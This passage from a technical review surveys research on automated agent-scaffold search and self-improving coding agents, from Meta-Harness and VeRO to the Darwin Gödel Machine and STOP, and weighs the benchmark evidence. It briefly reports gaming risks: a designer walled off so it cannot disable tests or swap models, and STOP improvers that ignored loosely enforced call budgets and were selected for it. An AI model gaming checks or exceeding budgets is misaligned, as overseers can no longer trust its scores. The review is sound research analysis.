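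Hu and colleagues tested this kind of search on small puzzles from ARC, in which the solver sees a few grid patterns before and after a change and has to work out the rule. GPT-4 designed agents for 25 rounds, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran them. Each candidate attempted 20 validation puzzles five times, so the search took at least 2,500 rollouts. In round 3, the designer wrote an agent that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs repeatedly used this pattern. The best agent had an elaborate feedback stage whose three main ideas had first appeared separately, in rounds 5, 11 and 12, in agents that didn't score especially well.

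That illustrates later rounds building on earlier ones, though it doesn't show that a designer without the archive would have done worse. The best agents beat the hand-designed ones on ARC, and on other benchmarks they led by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4 in mathematics. Current reasoning models do some of the drafting and checking without a scaffold, so the same designs would probably improve scores less today.

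*AFlow* (2024) stores its search history as a tree instead of a list. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which explores a tree of possible moves and focuses mostly on branches that have gone well. Each node is a complete workflow, and a model creates its children by editing it. When the search returns to a workflow, the model can see which earlier edits to it helped and which failed. Any round can also start from a blank template, which keeps the search from getting stuck on one mediocre idea.

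AFlow narrows the search by supplying ready-made building blocks. *A²Flow* (2025) names Ensemble, Review and Revise among them. The programs it finds can be quite ordinary. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* describes another team's 2025 run of AFlow, which took the recommended 20 rounds and cost about $44. The winning script drafts a solution, asks for a refined version and then checks that it includes the essential tools.

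### Meta-Harness

By 2026, coding agents were good enough for Lee and colleagues to drop most of these rules. Meta-Harness has no tree and no formula for choosing parents. It works like this:

1. Score a few existing scaffolds on a set of search tasks. Save their code, logs and scores in a folder.
2. Let the designer, a coding agent, explore that folder with ordinary file-search commands. It decides what to read and which earlier scaffold, if any, to build on.
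3. Have it write two or three new scaffolds, each a single Python file.
4. Discard any that fail a quick trial, and run the rest on the search tasks.
5. Save the new code, logs and scores, and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, run the final test on the best candidates.

The main difference from prompt search is how much the designer can read. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs and code, compared with about 8,000 in GEPA. In their TerminalBench-2 run, the designer opened a median of 82 files per round, split about evenly between earlier code and logs.

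An experiment on text classification tested whether access to the logs matters. A designer that saw only code and scores reached 41.3% at best. Adding written summaries of the attempts gave 38.7%, and full access to the raw logs gave 56.7%. A control that drew independent designs from the starting point, with the same number of evaluations, reached 44.2%. The 12.5-point lead over this control is much better evidence that reading past failures can help than GEPA's results on prompts, where Chen's similar memoryless control tied with GEPA. However, the experiment covered only one kind of task, and the scores come from the same tasks used in the search.

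The held-out gains are smaller. GPT-OSS-120B predicted criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of chemical reactions from their products. The discovered scaffold averaged 48.6%, against 40.9% for Agentic Context Engineering, the playbook method, while adding less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. Most of the lead came from the legal cases, where it scored 45%, against 29% for the playbook method. It scored 2 points lower on the chemistry task. The scaffold lists every possible label, shows one relevant example of each, and then puts very similar examples with different labels side by side. On nine datasets not used in the search, it led by 2.9 points.

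In mathematics, the scaffold could look up worked solutions in a collection of more than 500,000 problems. After 109 candidates, the search selected a program that sorts each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or other, and looks up examples differently for each category. Across five models, the program raised the average score on 200 new olympiad-level problems from 34.1% to 38.8%. Plain keyword search over the same collection reached 37.5%, so the routing added only 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, although they used one of the five to select the program.

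On TerminalBench-2, the discovered scaffold scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built Terminus-KIRA, one of its two starting points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the discovered scaffold scored 37.6%, 2.1 points above the best hand-built scaffold. These leads amount to one or two of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The search and the final test also used the same tasks. Lee and colleagues defend this reuse as standard practice on a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the code for task-specific tricks, but there is no held-out result for this benchmark.

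In one such search, the starting scaffold scored 64.4%. In the first two rounds, the designer fixed plausible bugs but also rewrote the prompt to make the agent clean up after itself, and the score fell to 58.9% and then 57.8%. In round 3, it identified the prompt change as common to both failures, restored the old prompt, kept the bug fixes and got 63.3%. Three more attempts to change the same delicate parts also failed. In round 7, the designer left those parts alone and added about 80 lines of code that list the machine's files, programming languages and memory before the agent starts work. This was the best candidate of the run, because agents had been wasting two to four turns finding out these things.

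This is real learning from failure, of a kind that random edits could hardly match. The result is another one-time saving all the same.

### Starting from a bare agent

Lee and colleagues began with some of the best public scaffolds, whereas *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from an agent whose only tool was a command line. Its loop can edit seven kinds of file, including the prompt, the tools, a long-term memory and middleware, which is code that runs between the agent's steps. In each round, the agent attempts every TerminalBench-2 task twice, and a second agent reads the logs and writes up why each task succeeded or failed. The designer then edits the files and, for each edit, must record which tasks it expects to fix and which it might break. The loop checks those predictions in the next round and undoes edits that didn't work.

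All the agents ran on GPT-5.4. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, past the 71.9% of OpenAI's hand-built Codex scaffold. The gain amounts to six or seven tasks. It comes from a single run, and again the search and the test used the same tasks.

An extra agent searched the web and existing code for useful skills once, at the start. Lin and colleagues say it drew on the framework's own code and public references on coding agents. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), however, argues that the agent imports scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark, and disables it in its own comparisons. On either account, some of the 7.3 points may have come from outside the loop.

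Lin and colleagues then moved each part of the final scaffold back into the bare agent by itself:

| Version | Score on TerminalBench-2 |
|---|---|
| Bare agent | 69.7% |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% |
| With the new prompt only | 67.4% |
| Full scaffold | 77.0% |

The new prompt lowered the score when tested alone. The three helpful parts gained a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the full scaffold gained only 7.3. The helpful parts interfered with each other. Several of them made the agent check its work before finishing, and on long tasks the repeated checks used up turns. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with the memory alone and 53.3% with the full scaffold.

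The designer was also bad at predicting this kind of damage. In the next round, 12% of the tasks it predicted would break did break, only about twice the rate of random guessing. It predicted fixes more accurately, with about 34% correct, roughly five times the random rate.

The scaffold was developed on TerminalBench-2, where it also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5 to 10 points. This shows that it can help other models, but not whether it helps with other kinds of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of 500 real software problems, it scored about the same as the bare agent (75.6% against 75.2%) but used 12% fewer tokens.

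### What VeRO found across tasks

The largest of these comparisons is VeRO, from the company Scale AI. Ursekar and colleagues ran coding agents as designers 105 times on five benchmarks, and ran GEPA 15 times. The agents being designed all used GPT-4.1 mini. Each run allowed up to eight evaluations of its designs, and an outer program saved every version, enforced this limit and blocked the designer's access to the test data.

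The table gives average scores in percent for the runs in which the designer used Claude Sonnet 4.5. GAIA contains questions that take several steps of research, GPQA covers graduate-level science, TAU-Bench Retail simulates customer service, and SimpleQA covers obscure facts.

| Designer | GAIA | TAU-Bench Retail | SimpleQA | GPQA | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 7 | 38 | 61 | 60 | 87 | 50 |
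| Claude Code by itself | 13 | 43 | 65 | 58 | 88 | 53 |
| VeRO's agent, free to edit code | 26 | 55 | 73 | 64 | 86 | 61 |
| VeRO's agent, prompts and settings only | 11 | 42 | 69 | 60 | 88 | 54 |
| GEPA | 21 | 38 | 66 | 58 | 86 | 54 |

Nearly all the gains are in the three columns where an agent has to use tools. Allowing code edits raised scores by about 7 points on average over allowing edits to prompts and settings alone. No designer made much difference on science and mathematics questions. Ursekar and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 32 evaluations to check whether these searches had stopped too early. Scores on GPQA and MATH stayed flat across those budgets, and they conclude that the model is the limiting factor.

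The effect of a larger budget is harder to judge on the tool tasks. Scores on TAU-Bench Retail kept rising, from 41% with 2 evaluations to 53% with 32. GAIA scores peaked at 20% with 8 evaluations and fell to 17% with 32, but the same designer had averaged 26% with 8 evaluations in the main study. Two three-run averages at the same budget can evidently differ by 6 points, which is more than the 3-point drop seen when the budget quadrupled. The GAIA scores are also somewhat inflated, because the same 87 questions were used both to select each winner and to calculate its reported score.

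The designers were free to change anything, but they mostly changed the prompt. Ursekar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the edits made between consecutive evaluations. After the first of these stages, more than half of the stages included a prompt edit, and the variety of edits fell sharply. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that the designers return to editing prompts when a more ambitious change doesn't help. On SimpleQA and TAU-Bench Retail, the final programs fell into two tight clusters even though the designers worked under different settings. On the tool tasks, the best version usually appeared before the halfway point.

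The gains also depended on the starting agent. In a separate experiment, designers worked on a simple agent that scored 20% on GAIA and a sophisticated one that scored 44%. The best run added 11.5 points to the simple agent's score and 6.9 to the sophisticated one's, and the simple agent also gained more on two other benchmarks. In one run, a new verification tool raised the simple agent's GAIA score by 6 points but lowered its SimpleQA score by 18, where it added needless steps to easy lookups.

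When a finished design was moved to a different model, it beat the starting agent in 12 of 22 trials, did worse in 9 and matched it in 1. The best was a customer-service design that raised GPT-4.1 from 55% to 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 59% to 81%. On GAIA, one design raised GPT-4.1's score by 7 points but lowered Gemini Flash's by 6. Poor transfer explains only some of the failures, because six of them came from designs for GAIA and TAU-Bench Retail that hadn't helped GPT-4.1 mini in the first place.

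On TerminalBench-2, three designers started from Terminus-KIRA with Claude Haiku 4.5, which passed 27 of the 89 tasks. Their new versions passed 30, 27 and 33. Two designers fixed the bug behind 11 crashes, but only three of those 11 tasks then passed in one run and one in the other, as the rest failed for other reasons. The designer whose version passed 33 tasks left the bug in place and shortened the prompts and outputs instead. That version passed 12 tasks that had failed before, but failed 6 that had passed.

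### Why repeated rounds are still only search

All of these loops have the form $s_{t+1}=I(s_t)$, where the designer $I$ is the same in every round. Agentic Harness Engineering is the clearest example because its designer and coding agent share a base model. The loop gave the coding agent a much better command-line tool, 1,364 lines long, which brings up relevant hints from nearby files. The designer also spends its time searching through files and might well have used such a tool, but it is allowed to write only in the coding agent's workspace, so its own tools never change. Lin and colleagues set this limit deliberately to stop the designer from raising the score by disabling the tests or swapping the model.

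Meta-Harness shows that a fixed designer can make good use of a growing log of past attempts. But that log covers one kind of agent, and a search on a different task would start with the same designer.

Designers have improved, but so far people have made the improvements. Lee and colleagues say that rewriting the designer's instructions by hand affected their searches more than changing the number of rounds or candidates. They also think the method became practical only when coding agents improved around early 2026. *HERO* (2026) reran Meta-Harness as a baseline, using GPT-5 as the designer in the existing loop. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well different models design for the same fixed working model.

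VeRO gives a rough idea of how much a better designer helps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model in both cases, average scores rose from 53% with plain Claude Code to 61% with VeRO's own agent and tools. People built those tools, and no loop in these studies could have found that improvement itself. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) removes the separate designer by letting one model both solve the tasks and edit its own scaffold. Its small model, with 8 billion weights, did about as well as Meta-Harness on the same text classification task, but its method also trains the weights.

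## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that edits the program it runs in can use each improvement when it makes the next one. The premise is that a better coder will also be better at editing itself, because a scaffold is software. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a better way of searching source files may help an agent both resolve ordinary bug reports and navigate its own code. Getting better at other work, such as answering refund emails, does not help an agent edit its own code.

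Even for coding, an agent's skill at the task is only partly linked to its ability to improve itself. A bug report describes what is wrong, but an agent that improves itself also has to work out what is worth changing, and it could be bad at this even if it is excellent at carrying out requests.

### An agent with access to its own source

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an early agent that rewrites its own code. SICA keeps an archive of all its versions and their test results. In each round, the best version so far looks through the archive, picks an improvement and implements it, which can take about an hour. The new version then attempts a set of benchmark tasks.

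"Best" here means more than solving the most tasks. SICA ranks versions by

$$U=0.5\,p+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right)+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

where $p$ is the score on a task, $c$ the cost in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds. A task solved in 150 seconds for \$2 earns 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. If the agent hits the five-minute limit, it gets only half of the result, so a version can move up the ranking just by working faster.

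The score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main model. The rise was uneven, with scores of 38% in round 4, 27% in round 8, 47% in round 9, 27% again in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With only 50 tasks, chance often moves a score by about 7 points, but the larger swings probably reflect real differences between versions. The jump in round 9 came when the agent built a tool that locates the definition of a function or variable. Earlier, it had switched from rewriting whole files to editing selected lines.

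Robeyns and colleagues say that the five-minute limit may have lowered the starting score, making the gain look larger, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing, which matters less in ordinary SWE-bench testing. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, the starting version scored 65% and the round 14 version scored 67%.

Robeyns and colleagues also ran the loop on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where it brought little improvement. The agent often passed the question to a sub-agent running o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini alone scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science, while the whole agent system averaged 76% across the two. They suspect that the reasoning steps the loop added interrupted the model's own reasoning.

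SICA had trouble coming up with good ideas. Its first ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a run that began with a poor one, such as caching open files, tended to continue with variations on it. Robeyns and colleagues hoped that improvements in coding would compound, but a rising score can't show that by itself, because the score could also rise if the original agent had made all 15 changes.

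### Tests in place of proofs

Programs that rewrite themselves are much older than language models. Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could modify its own problem-solving rules, but that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed bad rules. In *Goedel Machines*, first published in 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that needs no such supervisor. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has formally proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The proof must account for all the consequences of the rewrite, including its effect on later rewrites.

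Nobody can prove that a change to a coding agent's own code will improve it. Proving that a tool for editing single lines helps, for example, would require proving how a language model with billions of weights will use it on unseen tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang and colleagues, tests changes on benchmark tasks instead of requiring a proof. This makes the idea practical but gives up the guarantee of improvement, since a change that raises the benchmark score might make later improvements harder to find.

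The system starts from a single agent with two tools, a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. Each of its 80 iterations adds one new agent:

1. Choose a parent from the archive of agents.
2. Have a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then describe one general improvement in the form of a bug report.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
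4. Test the child. If it still runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Because of step 2, the agents get most of their ideas from o1, whose instructions never change. The experiment therefore tests whether better coding agents are better at implementing changes to themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether they choose better changes.

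The rule in step 1 favors agents that score well and have few working children. An agent with score $\alpha$ and $n$ such children gets the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. With three agents in the archive, the numbers might look like this:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
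|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

A has the best score, but the system has already tried it four times, so B is now the most likely parent. Even C has some chance, in case its code contains an idea that proves useful later.

Full tests are expensive, so the system tests agents that look promising on more tasks. Each child first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more if it passes. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two gets another 140.

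With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the agents attempted the tasks with o3-mini, while Claude modified their code. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is a better estimate because the search hadn't used most of those tasks to select the winner. Three runs on the small Polyglot set ended at an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain there wasn't limited to one lucky run.

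A human engineer might well have made these changes. The agent's editor could now view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. The agent also began retrying if its answer was empty or changed only the test files. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one.

The best score in the archive never falls, so a plot of it always looks like progress. But on SWE-bench, the winning agent's ancestors included agents at iterations 4 and 56 that scored lower than their parents. Their later descendants still outscored every earlier agent. A rule that dropped every child scoring lower than its parent would have ended that line at iteration 4.

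### What the self-editing added

Zhang and colleagues ran three variants of the method to find out which parts mattered. In the first, the original agent made every change, even as the agents it edited improved. The second was greedy and always chose the best-scoring agent as the parent. The third had no archive and always built on its latest working agent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (small set) |
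|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The first variant is the most direct test in this group of whether self-editing helps. A fixed editor accounted for 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Letting the agents edit themselves added the other 11 and 10. Zhang and colleagues also report that the fixed editor's gains tapered off quickly after a good start.

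This is evidence for recursion, but not strong evidence. The paper reports no repeat runs for the variants, and the SWE-bench scores just under 40% may come from fewer than 200 tasks, because an agent had to score above 40% to qualify for the largest test. With 60 tasks, chance could plausibly produce a gap of 11 points. The full system's run also cost about twice as much as a run with the fixed editor or without the archive.

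Agents in the greedy variant also edit themselves, yet it finished about level with the fixed editor. Self-editing therefore seems to have helped only when the search also explored less obvious parents. The share of children that could still edit code supports this reading. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% under the fixed editor, which fits the idea that improved agents make safer changes. But it was also 32.5% in the variant without an archive, whose agents edit themselves too. That variant had to build on whatever its last edit had produced, however bad.

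The finished agents worked with other models, though the benefit varied widely. Zhang and colleagues put new models into the starting agent and into the best agent from each search:

| Search | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

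They take all four rows as signs that the improvements are general, but in the Polyglot rows the search had probably fixed problems with the original tools that o3-mini had and the Claude models mostly didn't. After 80 iterations, o3-mini had reached 30.7% on the full benchmark, slightly less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in the starting agent, and the new scaffold added only about one point for either Claude model. The 40-point gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench is much better evidence of transfer, though a starting score of 19% for a newer model also shows how badly the original agent was holding it back.

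Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. Another search used only Python exercises, and its best agent did about as well in the other languages as one that had trained on all of them. This makes sense because a better editor or a second attempt helps in any language.

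On Polyglot, the best agent clearly beat Aider, a popular coding agent that people had developed over more than a year. On SWE-bench, it roughly matched existing hand-built agents such as OpenHands, an open agent that used the same version of Claude and scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues started from a bare agent so that improvements would be easy to see. Their experiment shows that a loop can get from a bare agent to a good scaffold without human help, but it doesn't show what the loop could do if it started with a good scaffold.

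### Judging an agent by its descendants

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both favor high-scoring agents as parents, on the theory that agents that code well will produce descendants that also code well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that theory in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They ran both systems and, for every agent, compared the score the system used to choose parents with the best score any of that agent's descendants reached.

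The correlation between an agent's own score and its best descendant's score was 0.44 for SICA on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.27 on Polyglot. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.38, weighted toward agents with more tests. An agent's own score therefore accounts for at most a fifth of the variation in how well its best descendant does.

That result is a serious problem for the premise, but there are more mundane explanations for part of it. Scores from a few dozen tasks are noisy, which weakens any correlation. How good an agent's best descendant is also depends on how many descendants the search gave it. The founding agent, for example, is an ancestor of every later winner, however low its own score. The result shows that a raw score is a poor guide for choosing parents, but not how much an agent's edits to itself improve as it gets better at coding.

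Wang and colleagues replace the agent's own score with a measure of its whole family. They call it clade-metaproductivity, after the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. For an agent $a$ with family $C(a)$, which includes $a$ itself, it is

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\Big]$$

Here $U(a')$ is how well an agent does on the tasks. In words, it is the expected quality of the best agent in the family by the end of the search. Nobody can know this during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the family's test results:

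$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by the family}}{\text{tests taken by the family}}$$

Suppose the shop's original bug-fixer has two children, A and B, and each of those has two children of its own:

| Agent | Parent | Tests passed | Own score | Family's tests passed | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 12 of 20 | 60% | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| A1 | A | 5 of 10 | 50% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
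| A2 | A | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| B | Original | 8 of 20 | 40% | 28 of 50 | 56% |
| B1 | B | 6 of 10 | 60% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| B2 | B | 14 of 20 | 70% | 14 of 20 | 70% |

A scores higher than B, but B has the higher family score because both of its children improved on it, while both of A's children did worse than A. Perhaps B reorganized its code in a way that didn't help immediately but made later changes easier. The family score can reflect this only once an agent has children. Until then, as with B2, it equals the agent's own score.

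The system draws a random plausible score for each family, with a wider range for families that have taken few tests, and picks the agent with the highest draw, so it doesn't always choose the highest family score. It tests agents one task at a time, so it can abandon a poor agent after a few failures. It creates a new agent only when the total number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

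Wang and colleagues prove that a system with the exact value of CMP could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. It gives a reason to aim for CMP, but it doesn't show how good the estimate is. In their check on real search trees, the family score correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. They left out the branch containing the best descendant to keep the comparison fair.

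The gain in final performance is smaller than one might expect from those correlations. All three systems started from the same agent and had up to 800 tests each. GPT-5 made the changes, and GPT-5 mini attempted the SWE-bench tasks. The starting agent scored 40.0% on the 60 tasks, SICA reached 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine thus solved two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine. SICA's run broke down after 360 tests because its requests grew too long for the model. On Polyglot, with different models, the order was the same and the gaps were similarly narrow.

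A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on the 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that had not appeared in the search. The score on these held-out tasks rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, the leading hand-built agent, scored 39.6% with the same model, a difference of one task.

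### Comparing relatives

All the systems so far improve how the search chooses which agent to edit. The edit typically starts from one agent's failure on one task, which is little evidence to work from. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and gives the agent more evidence to compare.

Suppose the bug-fixer ran out of time on the discount bug. That may have been bad luck, but if the log of a failed shipping bug also shows the agent reading every file in the project before it tried anything, the fault is more likely to lie in its program. In one new kind of edit, the agent therefore reads its own logs from two tasks and looks for a shared pattern. In another, it reads the log of an agent from a different branch of the family tree that attempted the same task. If that agent solved the discount bug by running the failing test first, the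 bug-fixer can add this habit to its own code without copying the other agent's code, which might not fit. The search also favors tasks that some agent has already failed, so that more agents have attempted the same ones.

Liu and colleagues support the idea with a simple model. A scaffold has many components, each either right or wrong, and a task succeeds only if all the components it needs are right. If a task needs six components and one is wrong, a single failure doesn't show which one, so repairing a component at random has a one-in-six chance of fixing the fault. If a second task fails because of the same fault and shares only two components with the first, the chance rises to one in two.

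The model makes the logic clear, but it assumes the hard part, which is that the two failures share a cause and that a language model can identify it. The simulations have the same limitation because they set in advance how much more likely a comparison is to produce a repair, then measure how much faster the search goes.

On the real tasks in Polyglot, Liu and colleagues report that the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 50.8% to 93.3% with its weights unchanged. The gain may be somewhat inexact, because they mix scores from the full 225 tasks with one from a 60-task subset, and the starting figure seems to come from the subset. But if the final score is sound, the model could solve nearly all of these exercises from the start, and the original scaffold kept it from solving almost half of those. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another company's model, the same scaffold reached 96.9%, which leaves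 little room for later rounds to improve on this benchmark.

### Building up from a minimal scaffold

A research group at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory asked whether a model can improve its own scaffold without help from a stronger one. In the loop that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, describe, the model that does the tasks also proposes the changes, and it does so while running in the current scaffold. Each round has three stages:

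1. **Weakness mining.** The model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by cause. Two timeouts go into different groups if the agent kept repeating a failed command in one and never stopped exploring in the other.
2. **Harness proposal.** The model writes several small edits, each aimed at one group of failures.
3. **Proposal validation.** The system tests each edit on those tasks and on a second set whose logs the model never sees. It accepts an edit if neither score falls and at least one rises, then merges the accepted edits.

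On TerminalBench-2, three models from different companies improved on both sets:

| Model | Tasks with visible logs | Tasks with hidden logs |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% to 50.0% | 40.5% to 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% to 36.0% | 23.8% to 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% to 57.0% | 42.9% to 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues call the tasks with hidden logs "held-out". These tasks are held out from the model that writes the edits, but the third stage uses their scores to decide which edits to keep. This helps explain why every final scaffold improved on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. A loop that rejects any edit that lowers either score will almost always end with two higher scores, and some edits may have been accepted by chance. The counts are also small. The hidden-log percentages fit 42 attempts per model, which would make MiniMax's 21-point rise nine more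 successes and the other two rises six each.

The edits differed from model to model. MiniMax's edited scaffold made the model create the required output files early and stopped long runs of useless tool calls. Qwen's checked that the necessary software was present and kept the model from repeating failed commands. GLM-5's preserved settings between commands, which the model had been losing. These differences support the claims that different models need somewhat different scaffolds and that a model can find some of its own weaknesses.

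The starting scaffold was deliberately minimal, though, and a good hand-built one would already do many of these things. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from adding features that engineers could have included from the start. Lee and colleagues started from one of the best hand-built scaffolds on the same benchmark, with a stronger model, and their search added less than 2 points.

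## Improving the part that makes the improvements

A loop that rewrites its own improver can raise scores for many rounds without making the improver any better at finding improvements, because even a mediocre improver finds some useful changes given enough attempts. Promptbreeder, for example, evolves task prompts together with the instructions for changing them, so a higher score could come from better task prompts alone. Finding out whether the improver has improved requires testing it separately.

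### A swap test for recursion

Take the improver the loop started with, $I_0$, and the one it ended with, $I_T$. Freeze both, give them the same fresh scaffold $s$, the same base model and the same budget $B$, and let each of them search. The gain of an improver $I$ is

$$G_B(I)=r(s_I)-r(s)$$

where $s_I$ is the best scaffold that $I$ finds within the budget and $r$ is the score on held-out tasks. The loop has made its improver better if $G_B(I_T)$ is reliably larger than $G_B(I_0)$.

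Suppose the online shop has run a loop on its bug-fixer for weeks, and the loop has also rewritten its own improver. Staff now give the old and new improvers a bare program that sorts 60% of customer emails correctly. Neither improver has worked on this program before, and each gets 50 tries. If the old one reaches 70% and the new one 80%, the new one is better at improving things. If both reach 70%, whatever the loop learned was specific to fixing bugs.

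The conditions matter because an improver can score well for reasons other than skill at improving agents. If the new improver started from its own already improved agent, it would have a head start. If it were tested on tasks it had already worked on, it could reuse answers stored in its notes. The budget also needs to be enforced. When Zelikman and colleagues only loosely enforced the limits on model calls in STOP, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them.

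Showing that improvements compound would take a series of such tests, with each improver beating the one before it. A single good fix to a poor improver would be enough to pass once.

The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50% on SWE-bench, against 39% for a variant with a fixed editor. This comes close to a swap test, but it compares two whole runs and doesn't give the first and last agents the same fresh scaffold to work on. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) treats the comparison as stronger evidence of recursion than the rising scores, which seems right. The paper's four criteria for "recursive self-design" are easier to meet, because a loop could satisfy them all with an improver that never gets better: an AI proposes changes to a system, it can inspect how that system works, tests determine which changes survive, and later rounds build on the surviving changes.

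### STOP

Zelikman and colleagues ran something very like the swap test in 2023. In STOP, an improver is a short program that takes a scoring function $u$, a current solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a new solution $s'=I(u,s,L)$ that should score higher. People wrote the first improver, called the seed improver, which prompts the model for several better versions of $s$, scores them and returns the best.

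An improver is itself a program, so it can take the place of $s$. It then needs a score of its own, and STOP uses the average result on $n$ practice tasks:

$$\hat u(I)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\big(I(u_i,s_i,L)\big)$$

Each round of self-improvement is then

$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1},\,L)$$

In round 1, the seed improver prompts GPT-4 for better versions of the seed improver's own code. It runs each version on the practice tasks and returns the one whose solutions score best on average. In round 2, that version repeats the process on its own code. Scoring one candidate improver takes many model calls, because it has to run on all the practice tasks and each run makes further calls.

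The practice task was learning parity with noise. Each ten-bit string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. The solution is a program that predicts the labels of new strings. GPT-4 could not tailor the improver to parity problems because its prompts for rewriting the improver contained only placeholders for the task.

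The average score on new instances over five runs rose in the first three rounds, though the score in a single run could also drop. The seed improver bases all its suggestions on the starting solution. GPT-4's rewrites most often kept a list of the best attempts and built on those, a method called beam search. One version from round 10 kept the top three solutions and switched between refining them and trying wilder ideas, depending on which had been working better.

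Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver from round 4 and ran it against the seed on five new problems, with the same starting solutions and no further tuning:

| Problem | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
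| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

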